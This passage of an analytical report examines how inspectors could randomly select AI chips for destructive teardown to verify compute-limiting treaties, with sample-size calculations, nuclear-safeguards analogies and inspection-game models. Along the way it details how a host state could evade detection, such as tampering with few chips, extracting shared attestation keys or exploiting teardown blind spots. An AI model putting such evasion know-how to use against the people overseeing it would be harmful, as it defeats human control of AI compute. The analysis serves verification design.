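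A Chinese host would hardly accept a number from NIST, an American government agency, as the sole basis for a draw. The parties could combine it with their own strings. If they reveal their strings before the beacon publishes its number, neither side can abort after seeing the result, but a beacon operator who controlled the number and worked with the inspector might choose one that produced the selection the inspector wanted. If they reveal their strings afterwards, the operator can't steer the draw, but the side that reveals last can again work out the result first and abort. The three-party design reduces the risk from the operator, because NIST and the university would have to fix their inputs before drand published its number. A delay function would help with both risks, because nobody would have time to test possible outcomes.

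Dice are easier to understand. In Colorado's election audits, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have a seed of at least 20 digits. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) announced the meeting a week ahead. Officials obtained the seed from 20 dice, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). A public algorithm then turns the seed into a list of ballots to check, which officials publish the same day.

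Two rival states could each throw 20 of their own dice under a cover and lift the covers at the same moment. They would add the dice in pairs and keep the last digit of each sum, so that an 8 and a 7 give a 5. The result is random if either side's dice are fair, and neither side sees the seed before the other. But anyone who wasn't in the room has to rely on witnesses or video. Beacon records are easier to check from a distance, and the parties don't have to meet for each draw. Dice seem better suited to scheduled draws, where both delegations are present anyway, and beacons to draws at short notice.

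### The Flashbots sketch

The closest thing to a published procedure for selecting chips for destructive inspection is a set of notes from a workshop, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, on the Flashbots forum. The workshop was about how to find hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. Flashbots is a research organisation that works on the Ethereum blockchain and has an interest in attestation by secure processors.

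In the sketch, the manufacturer registers every chip in a batch on a blockchain, possibly including some deliberately altered chips to test the examiners. A randomness beacon then selects chips for analysis. Whistleblowers may also nominate chips, but must put down money as collateral. The examiners publish their results, and a second random draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers. This second draw prevents the manufacturer from sending a tampered chip to a chosen victim, and restores some of the protection that the Los Alamos method provides and deployed chips lack.

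The participants admitted that they "did not arrive at a protocol". They couldn't say how to check an examiner's claim once the examiner had destroyed the chip, or how to link the remains to the chip's identity. One suggestion was to do the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts.

Flashbots' *ZTEE* gives a fuller procedure, in which a draw also decides which examiner receives which chip, so that a manufacturer can't count on a friendly examiner. A second examiner checks every reported fault, and others recheck a random sample of the chips that passed. Flashbots also suggests repeating the process every few months with chips already in use. But the procedure assumes that examiners can inspect chips without destroying them, because Flashbots found no good way to tie images of a destroyed chip to that particular chip and worried that someone could frame a manufacturer. Two states that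 watched the same teardown would be less exposed to these problems, provided that both were satisfied that they had the right chip.

### Reserving some picks for suspicion

The whistleblower nominations let the inspector use specific information, which a purely random draw does not. In the earlier example, 200 chips were altered during a week of maintenance at site 12, and a random draw of 300 from the whole register has only about a 45% chance of including at least one of them. If an informant tells the inspector about that week, five random picks from the 250 chips switched off then would have a 99.97% chance.

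An inspector could invent suspicions to get the chips it wanted to study. An agreement could limit the number of picks based on suspicion and let the inspector name only a group of chips, such as those from one repair workshop. The chips would then be drawn at random from that group. Similarly, Colorado officials may choose to audit an election contest because they have "cause for concern" about the reported result, but a random draw still selects the ballots.

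Picking chips on suspicion could also expose an informant. Both sides can calculate which chips the random draw should select, so the host would recognise any additions and might guess who had talked. The inspector could hide the chips named in a tip among several other groups of chips chosen privately at random. Requiring informants to post the kind of collateral Flashbots proposes would discourage false tips, but an engineer who informs on a government risks much more than money and may not be able to pay anonymously.

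Governments may also hesitate to accuse a powerful rival. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. They propose that unusual patterns in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. For chip sampling, if a group of chips had a long unexplained shutdown or an unusual number of reported failures, the next draw could include extra chips from that group.

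The parties should make the normal random draw in full and add the suspicion-based picks to it. If those picks replaced random ones, a host could send false tips to use up the sample. The parties also have to count the results of the random and suspicion-based picks separately. If four of five chips from a suspect workshop turn out to have been tampered with, that doesn't mean 80% of the host's chips have been.

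## How many chips must be destroyed for a given confidence

The chance that a random draw includes a tampered chip depends on three numbers: N, the number of chips on the register; D, the number of those that have been tampered with; and n, the number that the parties draw for teardown. The inspector knows N and can negotiate n, but it doesn't know D. It therefore has to assume a value for D and work out how large n must be to probably catch a host that had tampered with that many chips.

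### The chance of drawing only clean chips

Suppose the host has tampered with two chips in the earlier register of ten, and the parties draw two. The chance that the first chip is clean is 8/10. If it is clean, seven of the remaining nine are clean, so the chance that the second is also clean is 7/9. The host escapes if both are clean, which has a chance of 8/10 × 7/9, or about 62%. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain only clean chips.

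For a register of any size, the chance of drawing no tampered chip is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is a case of what statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution, which applies when nobody puts a drawn item back before drawing the next.

A simpler approximation comes from looking at the tampered chips one at a time. Each has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. If the escapes were independent, all D tampered chips would escape with a chance of

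(1 − n/N)^D

For the ten-chip register this gives 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which is slightly too high. If one tampered chip is not drawn, the two drawn chips come from the other nine, so the second tampered chip has a 2/9 chance of being drawn, not 2/10. The difference is negligible on a long register with few tampered chips.

To find the sample size, let b be the chance of a miss that the inspector will accept. In the exact calculation, the first tampered chip escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N, the next with 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on down to 1 − n/(N − D + 1). Replacing all these denominators with their average, N − (D − 1)/2, and setting the product equal to b gives

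n ≈ (1 − b^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

rounded up to a whole chip. The table applies this to a register of 100,000 chips, and assumes for now that a teardown always recognises a tampered chip. "95%" means that b is 5%.

| Tampered chips (D) | Sample for a 50% chance of catching one | Sample for 95% | Sample for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 298 | 458 |
| 100 | 690 | 2,950 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 6,700 | 25,900 | 36,900 |
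| 1 | 50,000 | 95,000 | 99,000 |

If a host has altered 1% of its chips, destroying about 0.3% of the stock gives a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip. If the host has altered only ten chips, the parties would have to destroy more than a quarter of the stock to have the same chance, and if it has altered only one, they would have to destroy 95% of the stock.

### Why the number of tampered chips matters most

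The approximation (1 − n/N)^D depends on the size of the register, N, only through n/N, the share of chips that the parties destroy. The share needed for a given confidence therefore depends almost entirely on D, the number of tampered chips. With ten tampered chips, the parties must destroy about 26% of the chips for 95% confidence, whether the register lists 10,000 chips or a million.

If the number of altered chips is fixed, the number of teardowns needed grows roughly in proportion to the stock. With 100 altered chips, 95% confidence of sampling at least one of them takes about 290 teardowns on a register of 10,000 chips, 2,950 on one of 100,000 and 29,500 on one of a million. If the host alters a fixed share of the stock instead, the sample hardly changes. With 1% of the chips altered, it is just under 300 on all three registers.

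Baker (2023) states that random sampling works well when a violation requires many non-compliant items and compliant items do not vastly outnumber them. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, reach the same conclusion about audits of secret datasets. If auditors examine a tenth of the items, they have a better than 99% chance of selecting at least one bad item when there are 50, but only a 10% chance when there is one. The inspector therefore has to start by estimating how many tampered chips a violation would need, which varies greatly with the kind of violation.

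An agreement should also fix the number of chips sampled, not just a sampling rate. Karamuk and colleagues compare the two for 100 items, half of them bad, at a sampling rate of 1%. If the auditors always pick one item, they select a bad one 50% of the time. If each item independently has a 1% chance of selection, this falls to 39.5%, because the auditors select nothing in more than a third of such draws. The difference shrinks when bad items are rare, but with a fixed number, the host also knows in advance how many chips it will lose.

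### How nuclear inspectors choose their samples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian facilities to weapons. For part of this work it uses attribute sampling, in which an inspector classifies each item as sound or defective, without estimating how defective it is. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA measures the success of this sampling by the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material.

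The IAEA's safeguards manual (1982) sets D to M/x, where M is the goal amount and x is the average quantity of material in one item. The inspectors choose M as the quantity whose loss they want to detect. A state that emptied items completely would have to empty M/x of them to remove that quantity. Substituting M/x for D gives exactly the sample-size formula above. The manual also gives a shorter version, N × (1 − b^(x/M)), which makes the sample slightly larger than necessary.

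One example in the manual is a store of 12,000 items that each contain 20 kg of uranium. The goal amount is 1,500 kg, so a state would have to empty 75 items, and inspectors must check 470 items, or about 4%, to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. In another example, 360 items each contain 0.375 kg of plutonium and the goal amount is 8 kg. The state would have to empty only about 21 items, so inspectors must check 48, or 13%. They must check a larger share of the second store because the state can reach the goal amount with fewer items.

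For chips, M would be the computing power or capability that the inspector wants to deny the host, and x the amount that one tampered chip supplies. These quantities are harder to settle than for plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, because the usefulness of a tampered chip depends on what the host wants to do with it.

The manual also covers a state that takes material from several stores. Suppose inspectors check enough items at each store to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of the whole goal amount from that store. A state that takes a little from each store is less likely to be caught at any one of them, but it could be caught at every one. The IAEA works through three ways of dividing the 1,500 kg among seven stores. At a single store from which material was taken, the chance that inspectors miss the loss is as high as 90%, but the chance that they miss it at all seven is between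 4.3% and 4.9%.

Likewise, the host gains nothing by spreading its tampered chips across data centres, provided that the inspectors sample all sites at the same rate and count one hit anywhere as a violation. If inspectors drew 148 chips at each of 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 tampered chips at a single site. With five tampered chips at every site instead, the chance would be only about 14% at each site but still 95% across all 20. The manual also treats the problem as a game in which the state chooses the best place to cheat and the inspectors choose samples to limit its best chance of escape, which gives nearly the same numbers.

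### What a clean sample shows

After a draw in which every chip was clean, inspectors can also use the formula in reverse to calculate how many tampered chips might still be on the register.

Forden (2019), in *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control*, a report from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, does this for nuclear warheads. A state might move declared warheads to a secret store and leave fakes in their place. If K of M warheads are missing and inspectors check N of them (Forden's letters differ from those used here), the chance that they notice nothing is

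(M − K)/M × (M − K − 1)/(M − 1) × … × (M − K − N + 1)/(M − N + 1)

This is the same calculation as for the ten-chip register, but with more factors. For an arsenal of 1,550 warheads, the New START treaty limit, Forden finds that 50 successful checks give 95% confidence that the state has diverted no more than 89 warheads, or 5.7%. At 99.9% confidence, the upper bound rises to 197.

The rule of three is a shortcut for 95% confidence. If n randomly chosen items are all clean, the share of bad items is probably no more than 3/n. When a share s of the stock is bad, the chance that all n items are clean is (1 − s)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an s close to 3/n when s is small. For Forden's 50 warheads, the rule gives 6%, close to his 5.7%. For 300 clean chips, it gives an upper limit of 1%, or 1,000 bad chips on a register of 100,000.

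Forden overstates this result in a footnote, where he says that 95% confidence means only a 5% chance that the country could divert "any warhead" undetected. That is true of 89 warheads, but a single diverted warhead would have about a 97% chance of escaping 50 checks of 1,550. Similarly, inspectors who sampled 300 chips would find them all clean 99.7% of the time if one chip in 100,000 were tampered with, and 97% of the time if ten were. A clean sample of that size is therefore good evidence against large-scale tampering but almost no evidence against a handful of altered chips.

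The 95% means that if 1% or more of the chips had been tampered with, at least 95% of such draws would have included a tampered chip. It is not the probability that the host is honest. To estimate that probability, an inspector must also decide how likely cheating seemed before the draw.

Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, does this second kind of calculation for a proposed search for nuclear warheads hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. He assumes that every possible number of warheads is equally likely before the search. If inspectors then examine a tenth of the satellites with instruments that recognise a warhead 90% of the time, and find nothing, there is a 99% probability that at most 50 warheads are in orbit, but only a 17% probability that there is at most one. The starting assumption is pessimistic because it treats zero warheads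 as no more likely than several thousand. An inspector who began with more trust in the other side would get more reassuring figures, but much of the reassurance would come from that trust rather than from the inspection.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they try to show that a herd is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test. For chips, that would mean destroying the entire stock. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* notes that finding one infected animal does not show that the infection rate exceeds the threshold the survey was designed for. Likewise, finding one tampered chip in a sample of 298 doesn't show that the host has altered 1,000, although a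 single confirmed case would violate most agreements.

The level of confidence is partly a political choice. Forden notes that many policymakers think a country would be very unlikely to risk even a 50% chance of getting caught. If they are right, the parties could use the table's 50% column and destroy less than a quarter as many chips, for example 690 instead of 2,950 to guard against 100 tampered ones. But a host that expected a decisive advantage from cheating might accept those odds.

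### When a teardown can miss the tampering

The teardown sensitivity, q, is the chance that examiners recognise a tampered chip when they tear it down. The detection probability is the chance that at least one tampered chip is both drawn and recognised, so it can't be higher than the chance of drawing one. Karamuk and colleagues make the same distinction for audits. Their figures are chances of selecting a bad item, and count as chances of detection only if the reviewers can identify the defect.

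A tampered chip now comes to light only if the parties draw it, with a chance of n/N, and the examiners recognise it, with a chance of q. The chance that all D escape is therefore about

(1 − q × n/N)^D

Huber calls the product of sensitivity and sampled share the "effective coverage". Only this product matters, so examining 10% of the items with 90% sensitivity is as good as examining 9% perfectly. In his satellite example, this coverage gives a 37% chance of discovering that a state has hidden five warheads.

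If a teardown detects tampering in a tampered chip with probability q (its sensitivity), the sample must grow roughly as 1/q to keep the same confidence. When 1,000 of 100,000 chips have been tampered with, 95% confidence of detecting at least one requires 298 teardowns at perfect sensitivity, about 370 at 80%, and about 600 at 50%. If inspectors find no tampering in a sample of n chips, the rule of three's upper bound on the tampered share likewise rises from 3/n to 3/(q × n). Finding none in 300 chips therefore rules out a tampered share above 2% at 50% sensitivity, compared with 1% at perfect sensitivity.

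This remedy is limited when few chips have been tampered with. Even if the parties destroyed the whole register, the chance that all D tampered chips pass inspection would still be (1 − q)^D. With one tampered chip and a sensitivity of 80%, the detection probability can't exceed 80%. With ten tampered chips and a sensitivity of 20%, it can't exceed about 89%.

Sensitivity also differs from one modification to another, so the inspector should plan with the lowest sensitivity for any modification that the host could realistically make. Suppose that a teardown always recognises an added circuit but never recognises some subtler change. Tests on equal numbers of both would give an average sensitivity of 50%, but a host that knew about the weakness would use only the subtler change. The sensitivity q would then be zero, and the formula would give a detection probability of zero for every sample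 size.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when a state removes only a little material from each item. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann note in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* that an instrument will not detect losses smaller than roughly its measurement error, so inspectors need to test a further sample with a more sensitive method. Testing more items with the first instrument doesn't help. The equivalent for chips would be a finer imaging method, although no image of the silicon will reveal a key extracted through a software flaw.

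Larger samples also produce more false alarms. If a teardown wrongly reported tampering in one clean chip out of 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26% in a sample of 298 and 95% in a sample of 2,950. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method that allows for such errors in veterinary surveys. An analyst can accept up to a set number of positive tests and still conclude that the disease is rarer than a given level. Using this method for chips would be risky, because a host could keep its tampering small enough to pass as error. Re-examining each suspicious chip would be better than excusing a fixed number.

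### Drawing a chip from every lot

The calculations so far treat the register as a single list. If tampering affects every chip in a lot, the parties can do better by drawing from each lot separately.

Suppose the 100,000 chips come from 200 production lots of 500, and a saboteur at the foundry has altered every chip in one lot. If the parties draw one chip at random from each lot, they destroy 200 chips, and one of these always comes from the altered lot. If they instead draw 200 chips at random from the whole register, they have only about a 63% chance of including an altered one. They would need to draw about 600 to raise that to 95%.

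The advantage is smaller if the saboteur has altered only half of the lot. The chip drawn from that lot then has a 50% chance of having been tampered with, while 200 chips drawn from the whole register have a 39% chance of including at least one tampered chip. The table includes two more cases.

| What the host has altered | One chip from each of 200 lots | 200 chips from the whole register |
|---|---|---|
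| All 500 chips in one lot | 100% | 63% |
| 250 chips in one lot | 50% | 39% |
| 50 chips in one lot | 10% | 9.5% |
| 500 chips spread evenly over all lots | 63% | 63% |

When the lots are equal in size, sampling lot by lot is practically never worse than an ordinary random draw. The host's best response is to spread its tampering evenly across the lots, which leaves the inspector with the same result as an ordinary draw. Even this may be difficult, because a saboteur who controls one wafer batch can't easily reach the others, and a technician who can open servers at one site may have no access to the rest.

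One chip per lot is not enough if some of the lot is clean or the teardown is imperfect. With a sensitivity of 80%, inspecting one chip from a fully altered lot detects the tampering only 80% of the time. Inspecting two chips per lot raises this to 96% but requires 400 chips in total. With perfect teardowns and half of one lot altered, the parties would need five chips per lot, or 1,000 in total, to reach about 97%. Drawing from the whole register instead would take about 1,190 chips to reach 95%.

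The method also depends on grouping the chips by the right history. Drawing one chip from each production lot would be no better than an ordinary draw at finding the 200 chips altered during maintenance at site 12, so the parties would need a second draw grouped by site and repair history. A chip from the first draw could count towards the second, but choosing chips because they meet the needs of both draws would make the sample less random, so two separate draws are simpler.

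When lots differ in size, taking one chip from each would sample a lot of 50 a hundred times as intensively as a lot of 5,000. A host could then hide 500 altered chips in the larger lot with a 90% chance of avoiding detection. The parties can prevent this by taking at least one chip from each lot and adding more in proportion to the lot's size.

### The flexHEG proposal to test one device in a thousand

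The most specific sampling rate published for AI chips comes from Aarne and Petrie, who suggest extensive tests on a small random sample of finished flexHEG devices, "e.g. 1/1000th". They calculate that if an attacker had compromised 1,000 devices, testing at this rate would have a 63% chance of detecting the compromised batch.

The number is right, but the footnote that explains it gives the wrong formula for the probability that no compromised device is sampled. With a sampling rate p and n compromised devices, the footnote's formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is the probability of sampling at least one. The probability of sampling none is (1 − p)^n, which for 1,000 devices at a 0.1% sampling rate is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

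If inspectors destroy one device in every 1,000, their chance of sampling at least one compromised device is 95% when about 3,000 are compromised, under 10% when 100 are, and about 1% when ten are. These figures don't depend on how many devices the factory makes, but the number destroyed does, rising from 100 for a production run of 100,000 to 1,000 for a run of a million.

They also assume that every sampled device gets every test. Aarne and Petrie add that examiners could do the more expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, on only a random part of the sample. If examiners imaged one in ten sampled chips, the sampling rate for any modification that only imaging reveals would fall to one in 10,000. The chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 compromised chips would then be under 10%, and an attacker could compromise nearly 30,000 before that chance reached 95%.

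The proposal combines sampling with cameras and inspectors in the factories, independent electronic testing of every security processor, and random assignment of devices to customers, so an attacker would have to get past several checks. Sampling at this rate is a reasonable last check on mass production, where a change to the manufacturing process is likely to affect thousands of chips. If every chip had a backdoor, even the "small number" of random checks that Scher and Thiergart recommend would be enough, since three teardowns with 80% sensitivity would find it 99% of the time.

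### When repeated rounds add up

The parties can spread the destruction over several rounds. Suppose the host has tampered with 100 of its 100,000 chips, and the parties draw 300 every three months. If teardowns always detect tampering, one round has about a 26% chance of catching the host. The chance rises to 70% after four rounds and 95% after ten. The ten rounds destroy 3,000 chips, about as many as a single draw would need for 95% confidence. Forden argues that much of the power of counting warheads likewise comes from checking them over time and at many facilities.

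The rounds add up like this only if the tampered chips are on the register, already altered, for every draw. Tampering in the factory meets this condition well, because the chips were altered before the first draw, so each clean round adds to the evidence about their production lot. Tampering in the rack may not meet it. If technicians altered 100 chips the day after the tenth round, the ten clean results would be no evidence about those chips, and the inspector would be back to a 26% chance at the next draw. Clean results from last year's stock also don't cover this year's deliveries.

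Tampered chips that leave the register between draws also escape detection, unless retired chips stay eligible for the next draw. Further rounds don't help against a modification that the teardown can't detect, since the examiners would miss it every time.

Every round must also count, whatever its outcome, because discarding a bad round helps a cheat as much as redrawing the sample. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, 10 of 1,000 items are bad and 100 are sampled. A cheat who can secretly draw five samples and choose among them raises the chance of escape from 35% to 88%.

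When a violation is short, the chance of catching it depends on how the parties spread the sample over the year. Suppose the host needs 1,000 tampered chips for one calendar month and can get rid of them afterwards. If the parties draw 300 chips on a random date every three months, a draw falls in that month a third of the time, so the chance of catching the host is about 32%. If they instead draw 100 chips at some point in every month, they destroy the same number over the year, but one draw always falls within the violation, and the chance rises to 63%.

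## The host that tampers with only a few chips

The host decides how many chips to tamper with, and a careful cheat would alter only as many as it needed. That may be tens of thousands to carry out a large training run, but only one to steal a key.

### Shavit's calculation for training runs

Shavit estimated how many chips a host needs for a forbidden training run. Let H be the number of arithmetic operations in the run, a the number that one chip performs per day, and T the length of the run in days. Each chip contributes aT operations, so the host needs at least H/(aT) chips. If the host owns N chips, the probability that a randomly drawn chip took part is at least H/(aTN).

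The inspector also has to find evidence on the chip. Shavit's logging firmware makes its random records f times a day on average. If m days pass between inspection rounds, a participating chip has made at least one record with probability w = 1 − e^(−fm). With one record every ten days on average and a round every 30 days, w is 95%. To catch the run with probability p, the number of chips that the inspector must draw in each round is

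n = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − w × H/(aTN))] × m/T

The factor m/T reflects the fact that a run lasting several rounds gives the inspector several chances.

Shavit assumes that the host can divide the work perfectly and run every chip at full speed. The run then uses the fewest chips, so detecting it takes the largest sample. His guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H operations, because a record from the first H operations doesn't show that the host went past the limit. The table gives some of his results for a host with 100,000 H100s and a 90% chance of detection.

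| Training run | Operations | H100s needed if the run lasts a year | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |

The published numbers fit a linear approximation to the formula. For a 30-day run, the formula itself gives about 758 and 45 for the last two rows, so the table is slightly conservative.

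A host gains little by using fewer chips for longer. It could do the run of about 10^25 operations on 3,800 chips in 30 days or on 314 chips in a year. The smaller group is less likely to be sampled in any one round but goes through twelve times as many rounds, so the detection probability falls only from 90% to 89.6%. In all the cases Shavit tested, lengthening the run reduced the detection probability by less than 5%. He also proves that using more chips for less time never helps the host.

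Shavit assumed a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to carry out roughly 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The stock has since grown to 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to an Epoch AI count cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed, the number of inspections and the number of inspectors would both double.

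### If every inspected chip is destroyed

Shavit's inspectors read logs and look for damage, then return the chip to use. If they tore down all 232,000 chips they inspect each year, they would destroy 2.3% of his assumed stock annually. At $30,000 per chip, this would cost about $7 billion a year before any laboratory work, and 232 people could not do that work. A single host with 100,000 chips would lose only 771 a year, at a cost of about $23 million, and several thousand of its chips may fail in a year anyway.

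Shavit's inspector can succeed with an unaltered chip, because the chip's log records the forbidden run, whereas a teardown succeeds only if the chip has been altered. The two counts agree if the host has to disable the log separately on every chip used in the run, since the number of tampered chips, D, is then at least H/(aT). They differ if the host can defeat many logs by altering one chip, or without altering any.

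### How few chips a violation needs

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which set numerical limits on training. The table converts some limits of this kind into numbers of chips. It assumes that the host has 90 days, runs its H100s at 40% of their peak speed, and must tamper with every chip it uses. The last column gives the number of perfect teardowns needed for a 95% chance of catching the host if the register lists 100,000 chips.

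| Size of run (operations) | Where the limit appears | Tampered chips needed | Chips to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Illustration only | 32,000 | 8 |
| 10^25 | Ban in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 3,200 | about 90 |
| 10^24 | Ban on training in MIRI's draft treaty | 320 | about 930 |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of existing models in the same draft | 33 | about 8,700 |
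| 10^22 | Level at which the same draft requires monitoring | 4 | about 52,700 |

If the host wanted to finish the run of 10^23 operations in two months instead of three, it would need about 50 chips, and the inspector would have to draw about 5,800. That is more than 700 times the eight teardowns that are enough for a run of 10^26 operations. The assumption that chips run at 40% of full speed matters much less. At full speed, the run of 10^26 operations would need about 12,900 chips, and the inspector would have to draw 22 instead of eight.

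When inspectors trust chips on the basis of a sample, lowering the limit tenfold raises the number of teardowns roughly tenfold. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower limit doesn't by itself weaken control over known facilities, because inspectors monitor each chip individually, but this holds only if inspectors can also trust each chip individually. Limits may have to fall over time, since better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Shavit accepts that samples for a fixed capability would then have to grow, but he expects the most worrying runs to remain near the frontier, where they use many chips.

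Using a finished model takes fewer chips than training it. Aarne and Petrie judge that a host would have to compromise many chips to evade rules on AI development but only a few to break rules on fine-tuning or deployment, though larger-scale violations would need more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that software that classifies the work done on monitored chips would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all relevant clusters, because running a model requires relatively few chips.

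It may not be worth destroying thousands of registered chips to rule out 50 tampered ones if the host could more easily hide 50 unregistered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities with about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is trying to conceal them. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and looks unremarkable from outside. That estimate rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if the inspector can't find small hidden clusters, very large samples of registered chips add little protection against small training runs. Such samples would still help against violations that require a registered chip, such as stealing something that only registered chips hold.

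### When one chip is enough

If all chips of one model shared a signing key, a host could open one chip, extract the key and sign for all the others. D would then be 1, and sampling would be almost useless. The host could also take the key from a chip that was never on the register, and then no sample would catch the tampering.

The usual remedy is to give every chip a different key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on a security technology for AMD's server processors, describes signing keys that each processor derives from secrets fused into its silicon during manufacture. Someone who extracts one processor's key can impersonate only that processor. The key also depends on the firmware version, and knowing one version's key doesn't reveal the others. A host that wants false reports from 1,000 chips then needs 1,000 keys. If extracting each key damages a chip, D is 1,000 again, and a sample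 of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one damaged chip.

That protection depends on the security of the hardware and firmware around it. On AMD's Milan processors, researchers used only software to extract the secret from which the chip derives its keys, and could then forge reports for any firmware version. A patch closed their initial way in. Teardowns would miss such an attack even if the host repeated it on thousands of chips.

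In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, and SecurityWeek reported that attackers could use such keys to undermine attestation by Nvidia's GPUs. Intel (2025) replied that it still doesn't try to protect against physical attacks of this type. An inspector can't leave them out of scope, because the host holds the chips. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, concludes that a valid attestation no longer implies intact hardware. It proposes attaching a verifiable statement about who physically controls the machine and whether it is protected from tampering.

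Chip designers can also make a single success less useful. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security blocks inside AI chips that prevent unlicensed use, and suggests several precautions:

- Store only a public key on the chip where possible, so that there is no secret to extract. This works for checking a licence, but a chip that signs attestations needs a private key.
- Make any stored secret unique, so that reading one block doesn't unlock many others.
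- Put many security blocks on each chip, so that an attacker has to extract many secrets.
- Build redundancy into each block, so that changing a single circuit is not enough to defeat it.

The last two make tampering with each chip more laborious. They might also help the examiners, because a host that has to cut into a chip in many places leaves more damage to find. As a further precaution, the inspector can accept each key only for its own register entry, and for no more work than one chip could have done.

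Unique keys don't protect a secret that the chip is supposed to receive. Under the flexHEG proposal, devices could refuse to share an advanced model with any device that can't attest to suitable firmware. A host that tampered with one approved device might be able to copy the model out of it, and Aarne and Petrie warn that compromising a single device may be enough. The host could then run the model on unmonitored chips. Shavit notes that nobody can detect further copying once a model exists outside the rules. The parties could allow only a small, closely guarded group of devices to hold such models, but even in a group of 1,000 they would have to destroy 950 to have a 95% chance of drawing the one tampered device. Sampling is unsuitable here, so the parties would have to rely mainly on cameras, seals and tamper-resistant hardware.

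### The inspection as a game

So far the aim has been to catch a cheat with high probability, but an inspector may be satisfied if cheating simply isn't worth the risk. Inspection games, which researchers first studied seriously for the American arms control agency in the early 1960s, model this choice. Let G be what the host gains from a violation that nobody detects, L what it loses if the inspector catches it, and P the detection probability. Honest behaviour counts as zero. A host that cheats can expect to gain

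(1 − P) × G − P × L

which is negative if P is greater than G/(G + L). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition in terms of the chance that the violation goes undetected.

Suppose the host would lose four times as much if caught as it hopes to gain by cheating. A detection probability above 20% then gives cheating a negative expected value. With 100 tampered chips on a register of 100,000, reaching that threshold takes about 223 teardowns, whereas a 95% chance of detection takes 2,950. If the loss equals the gain, the inspector needs a detection probability of 50%, or about 690 teardowns. If the gain is four times the loss, the inspector needs 80%, or about 1,600 teardowns.

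A sample of 223 would still miss all 100 tampered chips about 80% of the time, so a clean result is only weak evidence that no chips were tampered with. The sample's value depends entirely on how the host sees G and L, which the inspector can only guess. An inspector who needs evidence as well as deterrence has to draw a larger sample.

Examiners' errors also weaken deterrence, because an honest host may be accused too. In Avenhaus's extended model, where false alarms occur with probability α and the host loses F from each, cheating becomes unattractive only when P exceeds (G + αF)/(G + L). Suppose that teardowns wrongly report tampering in one clean chip in 1,000 and that F equals G. The required sample in the first example then rises from 223 to about 290.

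Avenhaus also shows why the inspector should commit to a plan in advance. An inspector who expects the host to behave honestly has a reason to skip inspections, because they can only produce false alarms, and the host can anticipate this. If the inspector credibly announces its plan first, honest behaviour becomes a stable outcome. An agreement that fixes the number of chips per draw would commit the inspector in this way.

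### Whether the penalty is credible

The condition P > G/(G + L) assumes that detection always leads to the loss L. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what happens after detection. A rival might doubt the laboratory's finding, fear escalation, or prefer a flawed agreement to none.

Suppose a detected violation leads to punishment only with probability r, and the host otherwise keeps its gain. The inspector then needs P × r to exceed G/(G + L). If the loss is four times the gain and punishment follows half the time, P must exceed 40%, and the required sample rises from 223 to about 510. If punishment follows less than a fifth of the time, the host would profit on average even if the parties destroyed every chip on the register.

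In Aarne and Petrie's model of agreements between two blocs, the punishment is that the other side abandons its limits too. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of winning an unrestricted AI race at U. A bloc that cheats first wins the race with probability W, but the race ends in catastrophe for both with probability X, and a bloc that loses also gets nothing. Cheating is then unattractive if

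U × (1 − X) × W < 1

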